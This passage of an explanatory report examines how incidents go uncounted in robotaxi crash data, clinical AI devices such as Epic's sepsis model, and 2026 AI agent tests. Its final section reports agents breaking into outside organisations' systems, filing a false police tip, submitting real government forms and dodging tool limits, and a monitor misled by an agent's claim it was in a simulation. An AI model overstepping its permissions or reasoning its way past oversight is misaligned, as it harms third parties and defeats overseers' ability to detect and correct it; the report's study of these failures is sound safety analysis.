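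*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it can cover every company that reports to NHTSA, including those that don't publish mileage. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. The paper's results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but this method can't show whether a fleet crashes less often overall.

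Insurance claims provide a check that relies on different reporters, usually the other people in the crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the older cars in the overall human group explain very little of the difference.

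### The insurance institute's check

IIHS published its own comparison in July 2026. Its researchers removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, instead of raising the human crash rate to account for missing crashes.

Researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, crashes in which the automation was off and events that weren't crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For example, an airbag deployment counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

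Only 159 crashes, or 22%, met this standard. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of them, including 64 with no human supervisor. Those 64 happened over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same cities was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

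The result depends on judgement about which crashes people would report. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139. An error in the other direction, which would leave the human rate too low, is at least as likely, because many drivers don't report crashes even when the law requires it.

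IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent standards for police reports may explain the smaller reduction IIHS found there. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, human drivers in the city look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

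IIHS provides an outside check on Waymo's analysis, but it also relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". An independent audit could directly estimate how many crashes Waymo misses by matching police reports and insurance claims against the company's federal reports. IIHS concluded that the present federal system is inadequate for monitoring a much larger driverless fleet.

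### Harm outside the comparison

Under the federal order, an event is a crash only if it involves a physical impact, so a driverless car that blocks an ambulance isn't counted, even if a patient dies. Crash rates can therefore keep improving while this kind of interference gets worse. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances and firefighters.

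Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have caused them. The federal order requires companies to report such crashes, but Waymo excludes them to match police data, which also don't count vehicles that weren't hit. This makes the comparison more consistent. However, if a Waymo car stops suddenly and makes two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash isn't counted in Waymo's rate.

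The results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts object that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the comparison get little or no snow. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day with the mileage data, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's average driving would reduce harm, but it doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver or a professional taxi driver. Waymo says public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage are too poor for a similar comparison.

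### Driver assistance and the crashes manufacturers never see

Crash data are much worse for driver assistance than for robotaxis, even though millions of cars have it. A robotaxi company owns its fleet and soon knows when a car is damaged. Cars with driver assistance (Level 2) mostly belong to private owners, and NHTSA notes that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Even then, the owner may not mention that the automation was on.

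Companies whose cars send back more data can therefore look worse. If two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 80 through data from its cars while the other learns of 10 through complaints, the first appears eight times as dangerous. Tesla accounts for most Level 2 reports, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Tesla's remote data collection probably also increases its share.

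When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that even Tesla was unaware of some crashes, including severe ones, because of gaps in the data its cars send. A car can send data only if it has a mobile signal and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. Tesla mostly received data only when an airbag or another explosive restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, had fired. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

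The 18% is a national figure for all makes of car in 2021, so it is not the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla detected. Tesla also learns of crashes from customers, lawsuits and the news. But at that rate, comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes by human drivers would make Tesla's cars look five to six times safer even if they crashed just as often.

The gap matters less for the federal order than this suggests, because manufacturers don't have to report minor crashes involving Level 2 systems. It matters most for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, which often don't set off an airbag but must be reported whenever the car was using Level 2 automation.

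In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. When many of those crashes happened, the order in force required companies to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. NHTSA set out to check that explanation, whether Tesla still had crashes to report, and whether it had left information out of its reports. Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were until the missing crashes are added.

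Another weakness is that the order doesn't require manufacturers to report how far people drive with the automation on. Drivers use these systems heavily on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fair benchmark would need human crash rates for the same roads.

### Cruise's incomplete report

A company can also report a crash but leave out the most important part. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

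Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Its staff had tried to show regulators a video of the crash, but connection problems interrupted the video and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the state's utilities commission fined the company $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the cost of losing the permits. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

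The Cruise crash was in the federal record from the start, so a count of crashes would have been correct. But the record omitted that the software then moved the car with a person underneath it, which revealed a defect in the software. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision.

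## AI in clinical care: devices and software that few hospitals measure

Hospitals that use AI to read scans or predict which patients will deteriorate often don't know how many of its outputs were wrong, or how many of those errors harmed someone. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, know how far their cars have driven and usually find out when one is hit. There are two main ways to find out that a clinical AI tool is failing. Somebody can report an adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, or a hospital can compare the tool's predictions with what happened to its own patients.

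### Why a wrong prediction rarely becomes a report

The FDA collects reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Importers and user facilities such as hospitals must also report certain events. Reporting is optional for individual clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

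The FDA first developed this system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. A wrong prediction is often harder to recognise as a malfunction than a broken implant is. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out not to have it, nobody can tell whether the device malfunctioned, because even a perfectly calibrated device would be wrong about one such patient in five. If the device gave 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be faulty. But seeing this would require the results for all 100 patients, and each report covers a single event.

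A missing prediction is even harder to notice. If a tool fails to warn of an infection, the clinician sees no alert, and when the patient gets worse, the illness is the obvious explanation. As with the hospital incident reports described earlier, people don't report harm they don't recognise. Clinicians may also start ignoring a tool they find useless, and Babic and colleagues point out that this wouldn't produce a report either.

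MAUDE also has no category for several typical faults of machine learning. A model may work worse on patients who differ from those in its training data, or deteriorate as patients and treatments change. It may also give very different results for two similar patients.

### What the device reports contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared, or little more than one per device. Two product codes, the categories in which the FDA groups devices, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One code covers a system that identifies microbes, and the other covers a home blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product codes in their table add up to only 82%.

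The number of reports is a poor guide to risk. Many of the 275 reports about the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that did not reach the right people. The manufacturers with the most reports may just be the most careful to file them. MAUDE also has no data on how much each device is used.

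The categories are also unreliable. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and both indicated no link between the death and the device. A report classed as an injury concerned a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

Many reports leave out basic facts, and those about AI-enabled devices leave out more than others.

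| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, because the counts Babic and colleagues give for that field work out to 65%. The missing locations matter most here, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, and without locations the reports can't be used to tell which.

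Recalls provide a rough check on how much MAUDE misses. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The researchers found MAUDE reports for only 14 of the 43, and for 22 they found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Some of these gaps are harmless, since a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests before anyone reports it. The researchers' search, by device and manufacturer name, could also have missed reports that used a different name. Even so, a device with no reports may have a fault serious enough for a recall.

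*From model failure to system harm*, published in September 2026, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. It also notes that the literature contains no overall estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for exposure.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented local check concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

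Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They used criteria based on federal definitions to identify which patients had sepsis, then looked at the model's scores for the patients. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%).

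With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709. Flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. Only 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

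The Michigan researchers also calculated the model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Most of the gap came from different definitions, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after clinicians had stepped in, when a warning is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant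 little to hospitals or patients.

Results outside Michigan varied so widely that a hospital couldn't rely on a good result from somewhere else. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of this version with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget reports that a review of external tests of Epic's tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

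### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each health system trains it on its own patients' records. The training also uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

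The table compares Epic's own figures with outside tests of both versions.

| Version | Who tested it | Where | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Not given | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues (2021) | Michigan | 0.63 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
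| 2 | Dutta and colleagues (2026) | Mass General Brigham | 0.85–0.94 |

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on the same 227,091 hospital visits, and the new one did better at every site. Most alerts were still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases than it expected.

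The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% to 54% of all cases.

The study's definition of sepsis required clinicians to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated. The model was also live during the test, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small.

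In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version silently, so clinicians never saw its scores. They counted 5,832 sepsis cases among 198,494 visits under Sepsis-3, but only 2,366 under a definition based on the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the Medicare-based definition and 0.85 under a third. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, so the model was less accurate when a warning would help most.

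### Which hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues (2025) analysed a survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. So about 40% of all hospitals had checked their models' accuracy locally, and about 25% used models without doing so.

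Most hospitals that use these models reported some local testing of accuracy, but the survey doesn't show how good that testing was. A hospital that ran one test before switching a tool on may be in the same category as one that checks its tool every month. The data are from 2023, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, so current practice may differ.

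Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. But MedTech Dive reports that 79% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplies their health records system. Hospitals with fewer resources are often the least able to check these tools, even though they have the most reason to. Nong warned that they buy tools "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

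Few hospitals measure how well their AI tools perform, largely because doing so takes money and expertise. To test a sepsis model, staff have to store its scores, decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, and check which warnings came early enough to be useful. The FDA's reporting rules cover events that someone has noticed and don't require hospitals to look for errors.

Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. A model that predicts death within 30 days can't be scored until a month later, and a prediction about cancer may take years to check. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome, such as survival after five days, as a warning sign. This gives a result sooner, but it measures a slightly different outcome from the one the model predicts.

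### When treatment changes the outcome

Even a hospital with good data can misjudge a tool that works. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the record contains a warning but no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and a tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The next table shows how accurate the tool appears if clinicians treat everyone it flags.

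| Deteriorations that treatment prevents among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Apparent share of cases caught | Apparent share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 20 | 29% | 4% |

The tool makes the same predictions in every row, but it looks worse as it helps to prevent more deteriorations. A hospital that relied on the last two columns might switch off a tool that was preventing 72 of them.

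Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, propose a correction. It starts with an estimate of how much the tool has reduced the rate of bad outcomes among all patients. For the share of alerts that are correct, the formula is

true share = apparent share + reduction in bad outcomes / share of patients flagged.

In the second row of the table, the tool flagged 0.2 of the patients and reduced deteriorations from 100 to 60 per 1,000 patients, a drop of 0.04 per patient. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.40, which is the right answer.

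Nobody can observe how many patients would have deteriorated without the tool. Ansari and colleagues estimate this number from the effect of the treatment. To do so, they must account for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and no test can confirm that they have. The method worked well in simulations, but it applies only to tools that make a single prediction per patient or hospital visit, which rules out the Epic model because it makes one every 15 minutes.

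A hospital could instead hide the predictions for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy in that group. This is the most reliable approach, but it becomes hard to justify ethically once clinicians depend on the tool. Tracking patients' health avoids the problem of altered predictions, but health can change for reasons unrelated to the tool.

Treatment decisions can also make a harmful tool look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to predict cancer patients' survival and gives radiotherapy only to those predicted to live longest. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a poor prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured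 accuracy stays high or even rises. The paper's formal results rest on a simplified model of treatment decisions, but the example shows that stable accuracy after deployment doesn't prove that a tool is safe. Proving safety also requires evidence about whether patients do better with the tool than without it.

### What the FDA monitors in 2026

The FDA can recall devices already on the market or require changes to them, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) rates it highest for accountability among the regulatory systems compared. The paper lists the FDA's sources of information as its review before a device goes on sale, its published decision summaries and MAUDE, its database of adverse event reports. The review and summaries mostly describe a device before hospitals use it, and MAUDE contains reports of individual events, so none of these would normally reveal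 that a model had become less accurate at a particular hospital.

Measuring performance in hospitals matters more as devices change after they go on sale. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates. The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. Most authorised AI devices still use fixed algorithms, and as of April 2026 the FDA had authorised none based on generative AI.

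Babic and colleagues proposed that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They also wanted regular checks of how the model performs in different groups of patients. Such reports would cover faults that MAUDE can't record now, but only if the manufacturer knows about them. If the mix of patients at one hospital changes, the manufacturer may not find out unless the hospital checks.

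## AI agents in 2026: incidents their developers found weeks or months later

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, for example by running programs and visiting websites. Its developer can keep a transcript of everything it did, including the reasoning it wrote between steps, whereas hospitals often lack the data to check their prediction tools. In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic already had the transcripts of its incidents but had not searched them, much as the FAA had radar records of close encounters that nobody counted.

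### Who knew what, and when

The most serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. In these, a developer sets up an imaginary company's network, hides a piece of information in it, and asks the agent to break in and find it. The developer wants to learn what the model can do, so the agent runs without some of the safeguards in customers' versions.

Anthropic described three such incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, and a fourth in an assessment published on 9 September. In all four, the instructions given to Claude, Anthropic's model, said it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, had a working connection by mistake.

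OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates for this case come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The last two rows of the table cover less serious actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October.

| Incident | Setting | Happened | First noticed by | Developer knew | Those affected told |
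|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's system | Cybersecurity test | January | Anthropic | August or early September | By 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model enter the systems of three organisations | Cybersecurity tests | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | From 27 July |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | 20 July | Knew of the attack already; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
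| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | Test on public web pages | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | Week of 5 October |
| Other actions in Anthropic's October report | Tests and internal use | Before late September | Anthropic | Late September | By 9 October |

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites.

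Every incident in the table arose in testing or in the developer's own work, so the table doesn't show how often agents harm customers. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are active. That is plausible, but the searches Anthropic has described mainly covered tests, training and internal logs, so the table's lack of customer cases is only weak evidence that there were none.

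### Months to notice, a day to find

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, during almost all of which nobody was looking. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after the discovery, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report.

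Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and about another week to tell the police. A legal deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would have shortened only the second delay.

Those affected were mostly no quicker than the developers to notice the incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Some automatic defences limited the damage. Mythos 5 had put a harmful software package on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, and the registry's security software removed it after about an hour. The Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam. Neither defence traced the event to an AI agent, so the reporting chain stopped there. Hugging Face, the exception in the table, itself detected the attack and made it public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were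 probably responsible.

Anthropic attributes the late discovery to a gap in its monitoring. It had been watching its internal coding agents, but according to its August post, this work missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The four hacking incidents involved seven runs in total, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. Reviewing a random 10% of runs would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, and reviewing 1% a 7% chance.

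The Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The department found no sign of a breach of its systems, but it objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that, on the day of Anthropic's October report, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who told Reuters that leading AI companies have probably had other undetected or undisclosed incidents.

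In July, Anthropic pointed out in its defence that it had found the incidents through a proactive review, before any victim complained. However, the review was a response to OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic might have started it later if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack on its systems.

### The first search

Anthropic's search shows that an empty incident record can be misleading. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and before the search it knew of no break-ins in them. Someone who assumed that every break-in had been recorded and applied the rule of three would have put the upper limit at 21 affected runs per million. The search found six affected runs, or 43 per million, which is twice that limit.

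Even that figure was too low. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the large number of transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the fourth incident was in this set. An early version of Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. It then got into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information.

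This incident had happened in January, at least six months earlier. The first search missed it because it did not cover the incident's transcript, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed it. In a search like this, the capture probability is the chance that the search covers the transcript multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises the incident in it. A company that tests only how well its reviewer recognises incidents can greatly overestimate the capture probability.

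### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many other evaluations, and training environments. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
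2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for incidents.

The review found the known four again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Dividing the seven runs by all 481 million transcripts understates the incident rate, because about 98% of the transcripts in the wider search showed no sign of internet access, and most of them probably offered no opportunity for an incident of this kind. Transcripts without that opportunity do not belong in the exposure. Including them gives a rate of one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the one in 23,500 from the first search, although Claude had not become any safer between the two. The first search's rate is closer to a useful figure, but it applies only to models told to attack a target, in tests where the internet connection might be open.

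Finding the known four again is a test of the scan, and the scan passed. It rules out a very poor one. If the scan had found only a fifth of severe incidents, it would have had a chance of about one in 600 of finding all four. It doesn't rule out a mediocre one, however. A scan that finds 80% of severe incidents would find all four 41% of the time, and one that finds half would still do so 6% of the time. The 95% lower limit on the capture probability is the value at which the chance of four successes out of four falls to 5%:

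*p*⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47.

On this evidence alone, the scan could have missed up to about half of the severe incidents in the transcripts.

The calculation also assumes that the four known incidents are typical of all severe incidents, which is doubtful. All four happened in tests built by the same firm, and all involved an agent that reached the internet when it should not have been able to. The first stage looked for signs of such access, so a different kind of incident that left no web address or similar trace would be among the 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search. If the search had missed one of them, somebody would presumably have corrected it and run it again, so it would probably have found these four even if it was poor at finding new cases.

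Capture–recapture has the same problem. Both lists contain the same four incidents, so the estimated total is (4 × 4) / 4 = 4. Chapman's variant gives the same answer, with a margin of error of zero. Four is only a probable minimum, because the method assumes independent lists and these are far from independent. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had found every incident.

The wider search is still valuable because it covered far more than the first, and if there had been several more incidents like the known four, it would probably have found them. Measuring its capture probability better would require testing it on incidents its designers did not know about, such as realistic invented ones that other staff had hidden among the transcripts, or checking a random sample of the transcripts it had set aside.

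### Less severe cases in October

A month after Anthropic reported that it had found nothing else as severe, it published the less severe cases. It grouped them into four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites.

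Most of these actions came from evaluations. In one, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. At least one case came from internal use, when Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the required fee while working with an Anthropic researcher.

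These findings are consistent with the September result, which covered only cases at least as severe as the known four, but they show how much such a result depends on its severity threshold. A reader could easily have taken "no other cases of similar or worse severity" to mean that Claude had done nothing else to outsiders, when it had sent a false murder tip to the police seven weeks earlier.

The September search may not have covered that transcript. If it did, the web addresses in the transcript should have got it through the first stage, and Claude must then have overlooked the tip or judged it less severe. That would point to a problem with the reviewer or the threshold. If it did not, the search had a gap in coverage, because its 481 million transcripts left out at least one test with live internet access.

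In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the cases in late September. The number of cases is unlikely to be final, since Anthropic plans to disclose more as it scans further transcripts. Any increase in its recorded incidents over the autumn may therefore come from more searching and a lower threshold. Search Engine Journal notes that the report does not measure how often agents behave this way elsewhere. A developer that has not searched its transcripts would have fewer incidents on record and could look safer.

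### When the monitor believes the agent

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the hacking incidents. One type, itself an AI system, reads a transcript afterwards, including the agent's written reasoning, and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents it was tested on but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerns Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that the agent was doing no real harm.

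The probability that an incident is recorded depends partly on the system being measured. If two agents cause equally many incidents, one that concludes in its reasoning that nothing around it is real can look safer than one that writes plainly about what it is doing, just as a car manufacturer that receives less crash data can look safer than its rivals. Similarly, if a developer replaces a model with one that argues more convincingly, recorded incidents could fall while real ones stay level or rise. This can happen even if the agent does not set out to deceive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, although some of Anthropic's analyses weakly suggested doubts that the model did not write down.

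At Dallas–Fort Worth, supervisors took controllers' word on whether they had made an error, and the remedy was to check the recordings. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that something similar could work for agents. Researchers took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed them, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. A monitor that saw the evidence without the agent's commentary might therefore be harder to mislead.

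Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, do better and reliably catch the behaviour in the hacking incidents. According to Search Engine Journal, the company's latest measures also blocked every case in the October report. But Anthropic built these tools in response to incidents of this kind, so tests on the same incidents are weak evidence of how well they would catch something unfamiliar.

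### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Anthropic's analysts at first made a mistake much like the monitor's. The July report said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's behaviour. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

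The July report had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal model, the most recent of the three, stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Researchers later replayed the transcript from that point many times, for up to ten further actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but stopping promptly was unusual, which a single transcript could not have shown.

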